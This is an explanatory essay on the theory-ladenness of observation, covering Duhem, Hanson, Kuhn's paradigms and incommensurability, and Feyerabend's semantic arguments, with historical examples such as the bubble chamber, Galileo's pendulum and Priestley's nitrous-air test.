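# Theory-Ladenness of Observation and the Circular Relation Between Theories and Data

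## What does it mean to say that observation depends on theory?

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its content, description or production depends on theoretical assumptions. Norwood Russell Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made the idea famous in the late 1950s and early 1960s, though the French physicist Pierre Duhem had proposed a version decades earlier. Theory-ladenness matters because scientists use observations to test theories. If an observation already depends on a theory, it is unclear how much it can count for or against that theory, or whether it can settle scientists' disagreements about it.

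People can describe a photograph from a bubble chamber in ways that assume different amounts of theory. The chamber, which Donald Glaser invented in 1952, is a vessel of liquid, often liquid hydrogen, kept just below its boiling point. A piston suddenly lowers the pressure, which leaves the liquid hot enough to boil. A charged particle crossing the chamber at that moment knocks electrons off the atoms in its path, the liquid starts to boil there, and cameras photograph the trail of bubbles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out that a laboratory could train people to report the result as a whitish streak, a particle track, or a particle. Anyone who can see the photograph can confirm the streak. Calling it a track implies that something travelled along the line and left it behind, and calling it a particle assumes a good deal of physics,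 since nobody can see a charged particle.

### An observation language and a theoretical language

Hanson, Kuhn and Feyerabend were arguing against logical empiricism, a movement that grew out of the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s and was led by Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, among others. The logical empiricists thought of a scientific theory as a system of sentences, which people test by comparing them with sentences that report observations. In a passage that Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, treats as a classic statement of the position, Hempel (1958) divided the vocabulary of science into theoretical terms, such as "proton", and observational terms, such as "white" and "streak". People can decide "by means of direct observation" whether an observational term applies to a given situation.

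Correspondence rules connect the two vocabularies. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, quote an example from Carnap: if there is an electromagnetic oscillation of a certain frequency, then there is a visible greenish-blue colour of a certain hue. With rules like this, a physicist can start from a law about unobservable things, add a description of the set-up and any auxiliary assumptions (claims other than the theory under test that the derivation needs), and deduce a sentence about something visible. For the bubble chamber, the premises would be that a charged particle crosses the liquid, that such particles make superheated hydrogen boil along their path, and that a line of bubbles looks white in a photograph. The conclusion is that there will be a white streak on the print, which somebody can then check by looking.

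Hempel preferred observation sentences to describe facts about physical objects that several people can verify together, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial, or the clicking of an amplifier connected to a Geiger counter. Another view was that they should describe private experience, on the ground that people can be certain only of how things appear to them. Hempel's objection was that nobody else can check a report of that kind. A chemist, for example, cannot tell whether a litmus solution looks the same to a colleague.

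The scheme was meant to make this kind of agreement possible. Two physicists who disagree about particles can still agree about the streak, and if their theories imply different streaks, they can use the photograph to choose between them. The logical empiricists also had a political motive. Nazi ideologues claimed that Jews and "Aryans" had fundamentally different thought processes, and that German students therefore should not have to learn Einstein's physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical empiricists answered that scientists should judge a theory by observational evidence, which ethnic and cultural factors do not affect.

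Even defenders of the distinction between observational and theoretical vocabulary knew that the boundary was never sharp. Carnap (1966) remarked that philosophers reserve the word "observable" for properties like blue, hard and hot, while physicists also apply it to a temperature of 80 degrees centigrade because it is so easy to measure. Victor Lenzen, another writer in the tradition, let the boundary shift with the purpose of the work. A physicist measuring an electric current treats the instrument's pointer as an extension of the observer, but when the same physicist calibrates the instrument, the pointer becomes part of what is observed. Norton objects that Hempel's analysis cannot allow this flexibility, because it gives observational and theoretical claims different statuses and so has no firm foundation until someone specifies which claims are which.

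Later accounts often make the logical empiricists sound cruder than they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* shows that by 1934 Carnap allowed scientists to reject an observation report that clashed with a hypothesis. He also held that a test bears on the whole system of physical hypotheses, never on one alone. So Carnap recognized that observation reports are fallible before the critics did. The critics' objection was that scientists could not word such reports without help from the theories in dispute.

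### Duhem's laboratory visitor

Duhem, who first published an analysis of this kind in 1894, asked readers to imagine walking into a physics laboratory. The table is crowded with a battery, copper wire wrapped in silk, small cups of mercury, coils, and an iron bar that carries a mirror. The physicist pushes a metal plug into a series of holes. The bar swings, the mirror throws a band of light onto a celluloid ruler, and the physicist carefully follows the light's movement. When the visitor asks what is going on, the physicist replies that this is a measurement of the electrical resistance of a coil, not a study of how the iron bar oscillates, as the visitor had half expected. To understand how the bar's movement relates to resistance, the visitor will have to take a course in electricity.

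Duhem concluded from this that an experiment in physics has two parts. One is observing certain facts, which requires attention and good eyes but no physics, so the laboratory assistant may be better at it than the director. The other is interpreting those facts, which requires knowing the accepted theories and how to apply them. Duhem's second case was Victor Regnault's study of how gases compress. Regnault saw the surface of some mercury come level with a line on a tube, but he recorded the volume of a gas. To get the volume from the mercury level, he had to calibrate the tube, which relied on mechanics to justify the use of a balance, on hydrostatics for the density of mercury, and on optics for the telescope in the apparatus that showed how mercury expands.

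Duhem had a good reply to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that all this came down to vocabulary and that a scientific fact was just a bare fact in convenient language. Duhem's example was the statement that the voltage of a certain gas battery rises by so many volts when the pressure rises by so many atmospheres. A physicist can raise the pressure by pouring mercury into a tube or by working a hydraulic press, and can measure the voltage with several very different-looking instruments. An observer would see something different each time, but physicists count all these procedures as the same experiment on the basis of their theories. Because the statement fits endlessly many different scenes, it cannot be just a translation of any one of them into convenient language.

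Duhem's version is mild compared with later ones. The visitor and the physicist see the same bar and the same band of light, and differ only over what the movement indicates.

### Four ways for theory to enter

The word "theory-laden" covers several claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Schindler, in *Theory-laden experimentation*, distinguishes the influence of theories on perception, on the meaning of observational terms, and on what observers find salient. The use of instruments adds a fourth kind of influence. The bubble-chamber photograph can illustrate all four.

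*The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment* (Franklin 2015) reproduces a picture from a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. A trained high-energy physicist who looks at the picture sees an unstable particle decay into a proton and a pi meson. An untrained observer sees an upside-down V with one short arm and one long one. Perceptual theory-ladenness is the claim that in cases like this the physicist's theories change the visual experience itself. The picture alone cannot establish this, because the two observers might have the same experience and draw different conclusions from it. Hanson and Kuhn thought that the observers differed in more than their conclusions, and psychologists have since run experiments that bear on this question.

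People also attend to different things depending on what they expect to be important, even when they all see equally well. The search for weak neutral currents is an example. In a neutral-current event, a neutrino, which has no electric charge, interacts with matter and a neutrino comes out. In a charged-current event, a charged particle called a muon comes out instead. Particle physicists had long assumed, as a rule of thumb, that neutral currents did not exist. According to Franklin, the initial design of one experiment at Fermilab, an American accelerator laboratory, recorded an event only if it contained a muon. That design would have discarded every neutral-current event before anyone could look at it. The experimenters changed it after theorists told them that a recent theory predicted neutral currents. Earlier experiments had already detected such events, but physicists had attributed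 them to stray neutrons.

Semantic theory-ladenness concerns the words used to report an observation. "Temperature" meant something different to physicists who believed heat was a fluid called caloric than it means to physicists today. Similarly, someone who rejects current particle physics cannot accept the report "there is a particle" as it stands. The natural response is to say "track" instead, or "streak" if necessary, until both parties accept the description. Norton defends a general form of this response. He argues that scientists can eliminate any particular theoretical term from a description by going back to an earlier stage of the process that produced the evidence, although they probably cannot eliminate all such terms at once. If that is right, the parties need only a description that is neutral about their own dispute, which is much less than the logical empiricists wanted.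 Feyerabend thought that some rival theories differed too much to share even such a description.

Instrument readings also depend on assumptions. Physicists can work out how much energy a particle loses by counting the bubbles along its track, but they need the rule that bubble density is proportional to energy loss. Similarly, people using a mercury thermometer observe the height of a column of liquid and record a temperature. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich calls this step data conversion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, false assumptions behind a thermometer reading can undermine it even if the person using the thermometer doesn't endorse them or know about them. A computer can do the conversion without a human perceiver, so this kind of theory-ladenness would remain even if psychologists proved that beliefs never alter perception.

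### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward argue that theories typically do not predict what people observe, and that both logical empiricists and their critics were mistaken to assume they do. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had listed "lead melts at 327 degrees C" among the laws about observable things, but nobody finds the melting point of lead by reading a thermometer once. In a standard method, the experimenter puts finely powdered lead in a very thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, heats the tube, and takes a reading when they notice the colour change. There is always a small gap between the lead and the sensor, and no observer can tell exactly when melting begins. Repeated readings differ slightly even when the equipment is in good order.

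Let *m* be the true melting point. Each reading is then *m* plus an error that combines many small disturbances. If these disturbances are independent, additive, about equal in size, and as likely to push the reading up as down, the readings will form roughly a bell curve around *m*, and their mean will be a good estimate of it. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the readings divided by the square root of their number, measures how precise the estimate is. An experimenter might report 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees. The 327.5 need not match any of the readings, and the "± 0.1" does not describe anything anyone saw.

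The individual readings are data, the particular records that an investigation produces, and the melting point is a phenomenon. Woodward (1989), in *Data and Phenomena*, described phenomena as relatively stable and general features of the world, which theories can explain and predict. A theory of molecular structure may explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees. It could not explain why the thermometer showed a particular figure on a particular afternoon, because the reading also depended on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and how the observer used it. Bubble-chamber photographs are also data. Physicists used them as evidence for a phenomenon, weak neutral currents, and then used the existence of these currents as evidence for Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam's theory, which unifies the weak and electromagnetic forces.

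If Bogen and Woodward are right, it matters much less than philosophers had assumed whether a physicist really sees a particle or only a streak. It matters more whether the inference from the photographs to the phenomenon is reliable, which depends largely on statistics and on knowing what else could have produced the same marks. Bogen and Woodward held that scientists can establish the reliability of their data without the theory they want to test. Schindler (2009), in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction*, disagrees, arguing from the neutral-current episode that the theory under test can be critical to that judgement, and from a case in geology that scientists may ignore data that look irrelevant from their theoretical standpoint. The distinction between data and phenomena survives this objection and remains useful, but the objection weakens the hope that the distinction would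 make theory-ladenness irrelevant.

### Why theory-laden does not mean circular

None of this shows that theory-laden evidence is faulty. A number in a notebook counts as a temperature only given some background assumptions, and if those assumptions are true, it is hard to see what harm they do. Circularity, by contrast, is a fault in an argument. A physicist might use the accepted theory of energy loss to work out that a certain streak came from a proton, and then cite the proton as evidence about how some heavier particle decays. This evidence is theory-laden, but the conclusion is about the decay, and the physicist may have independent grounds for trusting the theory of energy loss. If the physicist instead cites the same identification as evidence for the theory of energy loss, the argument commits inferential circularity, which is the use of a measurement to support an assumption that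 was essential to producing it.

Philosophers disagree about how much trouble remains once these two things are distinguished. Franklin believes that the philosophical problems of theory-ladenness have been solved but that practical ones remain, such as experiments whose design rules out an unexpected result. Others are less sure that the philosophical problems have been solved. Do people who hold different theories have different experiences when they look at the same photograph, or do they only describe it differently? Could two theories be so unlike that no shared report would help anyone choose between them? A scientist who relies on an assumption to make a measurement needs to know which conclusions the measurement can support, whether later measurements could show that the assumption is false, and what to do if there is no independent way to check it. Machines that learn from data raise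 the same questions, with a further difficulty when a machine's actions affect what data it receives.

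## Why did Hanson and Kuhn say that scientists with different theories see different things?

Hanson quoted Duhem's story of the laboratory visitor but disagreed with Duhem that the visitor and the physicist see the same things. He thought the visitor has to learn some physics before they can see what the physicist sees. In *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, Hanson (1965) argued for this with an example from astronomy. Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe are standing on a hill at dawn. Kepler believes that the sun is fixed and the earth moves, while Tycho believes that the sun moves around a fixed earth. Hanson asked whether they see the same thing in the east.

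Hanson agreed that Tycho and Kepler see the same thing in one sense, since both are looking at the sun. If they were not, there would be nothing to discuss. He asked whether they also see different things in another sense, and whether that sense is more useful for understanding research in physics.

### Hanson's argument, step by step

Hanson argued that two scientists can see different things even when the same light forms the same image on their retinas, because seeing is an experience, whereas a retinal image is only a physical state. Someone who is drunk, hypnotized or distracted may fail to see the sun even though the image on the retina is normal.

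A better reason to say that Kepler and Tycho see the same thing is that they have the same experience. Each is aware of a bright yellow-white disc between a patch of green and a patch of blue, and their sketches of the view would match. On this account, they differ only in the interpretations they add afterwards. Hanson spent most of the chapter attacking this account.

Hanson began with ambiguous figures. People can see a line drawing of a transparent cube as a box viewed from above or from below. When the cube flips, the viewer sees something different, although the lines stay the same and the viewer would still copy them in the same way. Hanson denied that the viewer is interpreting the lines in a new way, because interpreting is something people do and it takes time. Herodotus must once have been halfway through his interpretation of the Persian wars, but nobody is ever halfway through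 interpreting the cube as a box from above. Hanson concluded that what changes is the organization of what the viewer sees. This organization is not another line or colour in the drawing, just as the plot of a story is not another detail in it.

Hanson then argued that organization depends on what people know. One of his drawings looks like a bird among birds and like an antelope among antelopes, and he doubted that people who had never seen an antelope could see one in it. Similarly, a trained musician hears that an oboe is out of tune without first hearing the notes and then working it out.

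The last step concerns what Hanson called "seeing that". Seeing an object as an X-ray tube partly means seeing that it would smash if dropped on stone, and that its target must be a metal with a high melting point, because the tube has no water to cool it. People express such knowledge in sentences, which can be true or false, whereas a picture is neither. Hanson thought that seeing had to include this element for what people saw to have any bearing on what they knew. At dawn, then, Tycho sees that the sun is beginning its daily journey around the earth, and Kepler sees that the earth is turning the two of them back towards the sun. This is the sense in which the two astronomers see different things and Hanson called seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking.

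### How much the argument establishes

The least secure part of Hanson's view is his claim that seeing involves no interpretation. His evidence was that viewers are not aware of interpreting anything, and he ridiculed the idea that interpretation could be instantaneous or unconscious. Many cognitive scientists now accept something very like that idea. *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (Yamaguchi and Sugio, 2025) restates Hanson's view in terms of predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain guesses at the causes of its sensory input and revises the guess when the input does not match. If a theory of this kind is right, seeing the cube involves much inference that the viewer never notices. That supports Hanson's view that there is no uninterpreted experience underneath, but it undermines his sharp contrast between seeing and interpreting.

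The cube is also not a close analogy for the dawn. Its appearance flips while the viewer's beliefs stay the same, so it can't show that a change of belief changes an experience. Hanson conceded that the sun does not have this sort of variable perspective and offered the figures only as an analogy. Almost everyone today agrees with Kepler that the earth turns, yet the sun still looks to them as if it is coming up.

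"Seeing that" has a different problem, because in ordinary English people can see that something is so only if it is so. Hanson wrote that Tycho sees that the universe is geocentric and Kepler sees that it is heliocentric, but these can't both be literally true. Saying instead that Tycho takes the sun to be moving describes a belief about what he sees, and Hanson's opponents had always accepted that the two astronomers' beliefs differed.

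Norton, in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that Hanson confuses two senses of "see", the visual stimulation a person receives and the mental state that results. When two people look at the same house, only one may recognize it as a childhood home. According to Norton, this is not mysterious if we keep the two senses apart. The charge of confusion is a little unfair, because Hanson said explicitly that there is always a prior sense in which the observers see the same thing. But Norton is right that Kepler and Tycho can use the same evidence even though Kepler recognizes something in the scene that Tycho does not.

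### What Hanson wanted from it

Hanson did not think theory-ladenness was an obstacle either. Norton cites Matthew Lund, who edited a collection of Hanson's papers, for the view that Hanson had no interest in using it against scientific objectivity. Hanson wanted to understand how scientists reason their way to new ideas. His chapter on observation ends by praising the observer who sees in familiar objects what nobody has seen before.

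Hanson's main example was Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars. Davey (2022), in *What Is Kuhn's Problem?*, retells the story to show how much argument the discovery involved. Kepler started from Tycho's observations. He tried a circular orbit and could not make it work, then tried various egg-shaped orbits and found serious problems with each. He seems to have thought of an ellipse quite early but put it aside because other shapes looked more promising. In Davey's view, Kepler showed that the ellipse was a reasonable conjecture, and he could do that only because he had worked through the alternatives. The conjecture still needed to be confirmed.

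Davey compares this to another of Hanson's pictures, a pattern of black and white patches that hides a face of Christ. At first Davey could not find the face. One patch might be the left eye, but then nothing could be the nose, so that guess had to be wrong, and perhaps the eye was somewhere else. Eventually the face appeared. Unlike the flip of the cube, this change in what the viewer sees follows a series of reasonable guesses.

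The Mars episode also shows that Hanson's thesis poses little threat to the use of shared evidence. Kepler used Tycho's measurements to work out Mars's orbit around the sun, although Tycho believed that the earth stood still.

### Kuhn's paradigms and the gestalt switch

Kuhn used similar examples and cited Hanson, but he drew a more troubling conclusion. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, which they use to solve puzzles and do not question. When important results persistently fail to fit, the field may enter a crisis, and a revolution may replace the paradigm with an incompatible one. In a 1969 postscript to the book, Kuhn admitted that he had used "paradigm" in two senses. It could mean everything that a scientific community shares, including its beliefs, values and techniques, or it could mean the particular solved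 problems, such as the inclined plane, that students learn from and model their later work on.

The book's tenth chapter, *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, compares a revolution to a gestalt switch, a sudden change in how a whole figure looks. The standard example is a drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Kuhn said scientific training produces similar changes, though they are usually more gradual and almost always irreversible. For example, a student looking at a contour map sees lines on paper, while a cartographer sees a picture of a terrain.

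Kuhn turned to other experiments because the duck-rabbit does not show that past experience affects perception. One used wrongly coloured playing cards. In another, people wore goggles that turned everything upside down. They were badly disoriented at first, but Kuhn reported that as they learned to cope, their whole visual field flipped over and objects looked as they had before. This is good evidence that practice can change perception, but not that theories can, because the wearers knew from the start that the world was the right way up and still saw it upside down at first.

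Kuhn called these experiments suggestive but said that they could not show that a scientist's controlled observations work in the same way. A psychologist can tell people that the card was a black five of hearts all along, but nobody can tell scientists what they were really looking at. Scientists also don't report a change in what they see. Someone who has just accepted Copernicus's theory says that they used to take the moon for a planet and were mistaken, not that they used to see a planet and now see a satellite. Kuhn concluded that historians would have to rely on indirect evidence.

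One piece of indirect evidence was the discovery of Uranus. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in places where Uranus must have been. One of the best of them saw it on four nights in a row in 1769 without noticing that it moved. In 1781 William Herschel noticed that it had a disc, which is unusual for a star, and announced that it was a comet. It was months before Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet. Astronomers with ordinary instruments then found twenty asteroids in the first half of the nineteenth century.

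This evidence can be explained without supposing that astronomers' visual experience changed. Herschel had a much better telescope than his predecessors, and astronomers who know there are more planets to find will look for them. Kuhn himself called the evidence about the asteroids equivocal. The episode does show that expectations affect what scientists look for and follow up.

### The stone on a string

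The pendulum is Kuhn's best-known example. Aristotelians believed that a heavy body moves by its nature towards rest at a low point, so they saw a stone swinging on a string as falling with difficulty, because the string kept it from going straight to the bottom. Galileo saw a body that came close to repeating the same motion for ever. Kuhn attributed the difference to Galileo's training rather than to sharper eyesight. Galileo had learned the medieval theory of impetus, which held that a moving body carries an internal power that keeps it going. Nicole Oresme had already used that theory to analyse a swinging stone in the fourteenth century.

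According to Kuhn, the two views lead to different measurements. An Aristotelian would want to know the weight of the stone, how high it had been raised, and how long it took to come to rest. Galileo measured the weight, the length of the string, the angle of the swing and the time each swing took. He could not have found his laws from Aristotelian measurements, however many he had, because they would not have included the time per swing.

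Kuhn added that Galileo saw more regularity than there is. Galileo reported that a pendulum's period, the time for one complete swing, does not depend on the size of the swing, even for swings as wide as 90 degrees. In fact, a pendulum released at 90 degrees from the vertical has a period about 18 per cent longer than the same pendulum making small swings. Kuhn thought that Galileo's paradigm had made the regularity seem obvious.

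Kuhn acknowledged that the Aristotelians left no discussions of swinging stones, which weakens the example because he had to reconstruct what they would have seen. He thought their writings on falling stones showed the same contrast, since Aristotle measured a fall by its total distance and total time and so had no use for speed at an instant. Even so, the example mainly shows that theories influence which data people collect. An Aristotelian who agreed to time the swings would have got the same numbers as Galileo. And as Kuhn noted, physicists working in Galileo's own tradition later eliminated the error about wide swings.

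### Different worlds

Kuhn wrote that although the world does not change when a paradigm does, "the scientist afterward works in a different world," and he knew this sounded paradoxical. He resisted the usual view that Aristotle and Galileo interpreted the same data differently, because he thought scientists need a paradigm before they have any data to interpret. But he admitted that he could not entirely give up the usual view, since nobody had developed a replacement.

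In the postscript, Kuhn makes the claim more definite by distinguishing stimuli, the physical signals that reach the senses, from the sensations they produce. Two people who look in the same direction from the same place receive almost the same stimuli, but their sensations may differ because education partly shapes how those stimuli are processed. If the members of two groups regularly have different sensations from the same stimuli, they in a sense live in different worlds. Kuhn presents this as a hypothesis about vision that scientists could investigate.

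Kuhn also withdrew his book's description of physicists as seeing electrons and electric currents, calling it a metaphor that he would eventually have to replace. A physicist who reads an ammeter probably has the same sensation as anyone else who looks at the needle. Kuhn still maintained that a physicist looking into a cloud chamber literally sees particle tracks where a layperson sees droplets. He gave no experimental evidence for this, and it is hard to see why the cloud chamber should differ from the ammeter.

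Later still, Kuhn described himself as "a Kantian with moveable categories", according to Davey. Immanuel Kant had argued that basic concepts structure any world that people can experience. Kuhn thought these concepts can change when science does. Davey doubts that Kuhn already held this view in 1962, because Kuhn would then have had an answer to the paradox and would have written the chapter differently.

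### Incommensurability

Kuhn said that the paradigms before and after a revolution are often incommensurable, meaning that scientists have no common measure for settling which is better. The word comes from geometry, where two lengths, such as the side and diagonal of a square, are incommensurable if no unit fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn had in mind several differences between paradigms besides those in perception.

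Scientists classify things differently after a scientific revolution while keeping the old words. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and moon, but not the earth, as planets. Kuhn pointed out that people learn such words largely from examples, so they cannot clear up a misunderstanding just by stating definitions. Feyerabend took a more extreme view of changes in meaning.

Scientists on the two sides may also disagree about what a good theory has to explain. Many seventeenth-century scientists thought that a proper explanation of motion had to refer to particles pushing one another, so by their standard Isaac Newton's gravity was a serious failure. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost all scientists accepted gravity as a basic property of matter. Kuhn denied that this change had raised or lowered the standard. He said that each group's argument is circular because it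 relies on its own paradigm to defend that paradigm, and that such an argument can persuade people but cannot compel anyone who refuses to "step into the circle". The two sides take for granted a view about which problems matter, rather than an assumption behind a measurement, so this is not inferential circularity.

Critics took Kuhn to mean that scientists on opposite sides cannot communicate and have no good reasons for choosing a theory. In the postscript he rejected both claims. Rivals share everyday language and most of their scientific language, and they can learn to translate the rest. They also share values such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness. But two scientists can weigh these values differently without either making a mistake, and no rule forces them to agree. Kuhn denied that this made him a relativist, because he thought later theories are better than earlier ones at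 solving puzzles, though he did not think they come closer to describing what is really there.

### Is changing theories like a gestalt switch?

Norton argues that choosing a theory differs from a gestalt switch in a crucial way. A gestalt switch is automatic, private and largely out of a person's control, whereas scientists choose between theories by reflecting carefully and arguing in public. Norton's example is the disagreement between Albert Einstein and Hendrik Lorentz, who explained many of the same results with an ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They corresponded at length and never agreed, but each could accurately summarize how they differed. Lorentz wrote that Einstein "simply postulates what we have deduced" with some difficulty from the equations of electromagnetism. We would not expect people experiencing different gestalts to understand each other so well.

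The best reply on Kuhn's behalf is that by 1969 he had separated being persuaded from being converted. He described physicists who met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age and found the arguments convincing, but never felt at home in the new theory and used it like a foreign language. On this view, scientists persuade each other through public argument, and the gestalt switch is an analogy for becoming fluent in the new theory. Kuhn also expected that capable scientists could understand each other, accept the same results and still weigh them differently, so Einstein and Lorentz are not a counterexample.

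This position is reasonable, but it means that the argument about vision adds very little to the argument about values. If Einstein and Lorentz disagreed about how much weight to give various considerations, they could have done so while seeing exactly the same things. Kuhn nonetheless continued to say that a conversion like a gestalt switch was central to a scientific revolution.

Davey thinks Kuhn should have followed Hanson here. Kuhn held that scientists deliberate within a way of seeing they already have, so deliberation cannot take them from one paradigm to the next. For Hanson's Kepler, the new way of seeing was the result of deliberation. One could object that Kepler also took much of the old physics for granted. Davey answers that Kepler was prepared to give up any part of it if necessary, and that only in hindsight can anyone tell which parts would survive. Deliberation fits the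 history of the Mars orbit better than a sudden switch does.

### Priestley, Lavoisier and the nitrous-air test

Kuhn wrote that Antoine Lavoisier saw oxygen where Joseph Priestley had seen dephlogisticated air. Chemists believed that burning bodies released a substance called phlogiston, and that dephlogisticated air contained unusually little of it. Both men used the same test for the quality of air, so we can check what they had in common.

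Priestley had devised the test. The chemist traps a sample of air over water in a tube and adds a measured amount of "nitrous air" (now called nitric oxide). Red fumes appear and dissolve, the gas shrinks, and the water rises. The more the gas shrinks, the better the air supports breathing and burning.

Priestley thought that nitrous air gave up phlogiston to the sample. Phlogiston theorists held that air lost some elasticity when it absorbed phlogiston, and Kuhn mentions that they used this to explain why air shrinks when something burns in a closed vessel. On this view, air with less phlogiston can absorb more, so it shrinks more. In the explanation that grew out of Lavoisier's work, nitric oxide combines with the oxygen in the sample and the product dissolves in the water, so air with more oxygen shrinks more. Two chemists who held these different theories could read the same water level,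 and one would take it as a measure of how little phlogiston the sample contained and the other as a measure of its oxygen.

The nitrous air test misled both Priestley and Lavoisier at first because it gave similar results for ordinary air and pure oxygen. The usual test mixed two measures of air with one of nitrous air. In modern terms, nitrous air is nitric oxide, and two volumes of it combine with roughly one of oxygen. Ordinary air is about 21 per cent oxygen, so two measures contain 0.42 of a measure of oxygen. This removes 0.84 of a measure of nitric oxide, leaving about 1.74 of the original three measures. With pure oxygen, the single measure of nitric oxide runs out after using up half a measure of oxygen, leaving 1.5 measures. In practice it was easy to mistake one result for the other. In a report from the spring of 1775, which Kuhn quotes, Lavoisier described the gas from heated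 red oxide of mercury as "air itself entire", though he added that it was purer and more respirable. Priestley had also taken it for ordinary air, until he added more nitrous air and the gas went on shrinking. With four measures of nitric oxide, two measures of pure oxygen would disappear almost completely.

So their assumptions about air affected the design of the test, and chemists who followed the recipe were likely to miss what was special about the new gas. But belief in phlogiston did not stop Priestley from noticing that the water kept rising. There is also no sign that the two men had different visual experiences when they looked at the tube. They could agree on the level of the water and on which samples were better.

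They could not use the water level to choose between their theories, since both theories implied that better air would shrink more. They needed other evidence, such as the fact that metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if burning metals lose a substance. Kuhn's point about standards applies here. Phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, because it held that all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry had no replacement for this explanation, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists stopped expecting one. Priestley never accepted that the gas was a distinct substance, and a chemist who minded losing the phlogiston explanation could side with him for a while and still read the water levels correctly.

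## Why did Feyerabend say that rival theories share no observations?

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher who was Kuhn's colleague at Berkeley in the early 1960s, based his argument mainly on language rather than visual experience. He thought that if two scientists' theories are different enough, they mean different things by the same words, so they are not making the same report even when they look at the same instrument and say the same words. Priestley and Lavoisier could agree about the height of the water in a tube, for example, but Feyerabend thought that this kind of agreement can be misleading.

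In his 1958 paper *An Attempt at a Realistic Interpretation of Experience*, Feyerabend argued that the theories people use to explain what they observe also determine what their observation reports mean, so the reports change meaning when the theories change. The paper condensed his 1951 doctoral thesis from Vienna. He developed the idea further in papers in 1962 and 1965 and in a 1975 book.

### Observers as measuring instruments

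Feyerabend's 1962 paper *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* compares human observers to measuring instruments. A person could watch the needle of a voltmeter and understand every process inside the case without being able to work out that the needle indicates voltage. To work that out, they need a theory that connects the needle's position with something else. When the theory changes, scientists reinterpret the readings. Chemists who believed in phlogiston weighed substances before and after burning and took the difference as a measure of the phlogiston gained or lost. Galileo's thermoscope, a forerunner of the thermometer, at first seemed to measure a property of the hot body alone. Physicists later realized that its reading also depended on the pressure of the atmosphere and the shape of the vessel.

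Nobody insists that instrument readings keep their old meaning when theories change. Feyerabend complained that philosophers do insist on this when the instrument is a human being. A trained observer responds to a situation by producing a sentence, such as "this is a raven". According to Feyerabend, the sentence counts as an observation report because of how the observer produced it, but its cause does not determine its meaning, just as the current that moves a needle does not determine what the needle indicates. He called this the pragmatic theory of observation. He found it in the work of Carnap and Karl Popper in the 1930s, and he thought Carnap had since dropped it without saying so.

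Feyerabend argued that even the words in reports of sensations get their meaning from conventions, which people can change. People in pain feel a strong urge to say "I am in pain", but he held that this urge is only a fact about the speaker and does not permanently fix the meaning of "pain". In the third edition of *Against Method*, first published in 1975, Feyerabend (1993) explained that the role of convention is hard to notice because children learn to respond to familiar situations with particular phrases, and eventually the phrase and the appearance seem inseparable.

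Feyerabend also proposed a thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which scientists connect equipment to register the quantity they are interested in. They could test a theory against the equipment's output just as well as against records of what people perceived. On this view, testing theories does not require perceptual experience.

The comparison with instruments is a good reason to separate the cause of a report from its meaning, but it doesn't show that the meaning comes from the theory under test. Someone who reports that a needle points to seven has to know about needles and numbers, and two physicists who disagree about electricity may share all that knowledge. To reach his conclusion, Feyerabend needed to show that a new theory can change the meaning of even the simplest reports in its field.

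### Impetus and momentum

Nagel had argued that scientists explain an older theory by deducing its laws from a newer one, and that the older theory's words keep their meanings. Feyerabend tried to refute this with the medieval theory of impetus. Its defenders believed that every motion needs a mover, and that a stone leaves the hand with an internal force, its impetus, which pushes it along until air resistance and gravity use it up. So, on their theory, a body in empty space with no outside force acting on it keeps its impetus and moves at a constant speed.

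This looks almost the same as Newton's first law, and the numbers match too. In Newton's physics, a 2-kilogram stone moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 units, and the measure that medieval writers proposed for impetus also gives 6. These similarities don't show that "impetus" was just an old word for momentum.

Feyerabend argued that nobody can define "impetus" in Newton's terms. Impetus is the cause of a stone's motion, whereas momentum is a result of it. In Newton's physics, a stone moving steadily through empty space has no force pushing it, so anyone who looks for a force to identify with the impetus will get zero instead of the value of the impetus. A physicist also can't add the hypothesis that impetus and momentum always occur together, because that would mean something is pushing the stone, which Newton's theory denies. Feyerabend therefore called the two sets of concepts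 incommensurable.

In the 1965 paper *Problems of Empiricism*, Feyerabend extended this conclusion from a theoretical word to observation. Norton quotes the main passages in *The Terminal Obsession*. Feyerabend argued that observation sentences have no meaning until people connect them with a theory. If two very general theories give different meanings to all the descriptive words in their field, then at some point they will share no statements, including observation statements. In Feyerabend's words, "each theory will possess its own experience". A crucial experiment, whose result decides between two theories, is then impossible, because there is no sentence that both sides accept as a description of what happened.

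Feyerabend meant this to apply only to some scientific disagreements. According to Sirtes and Oberheim's *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, he usually restricted incommensurability to theories with no limits on what they apply to, and he gave only three examples: the replacement of impetus theory by Newton's mechanics, of classical thermodynamics by the kinetic theory of heat, and of Newton's mechanics by relativity. Kuhn used the word much more widely, including for the phlogiston and oxygen theories.

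Even within these limits, it is hard to see how Feyerabend's argument could be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* describes him as holding both that one sentence makes incompatible statements under different theories and that no logical relations connect rival worldviews. But two statements are incompatible only if one denies something the other affirms, which requires a common subject. If "mass" in Newton's theory and "mass" in Einstein's have nothing to do with each other, the theories do not conflict, and nobody has to choose between them. Norton thinks a word like "mass" can keep referring to the same quantity even as physicists' beliefs about it change, which would explain how the theories can disagree.

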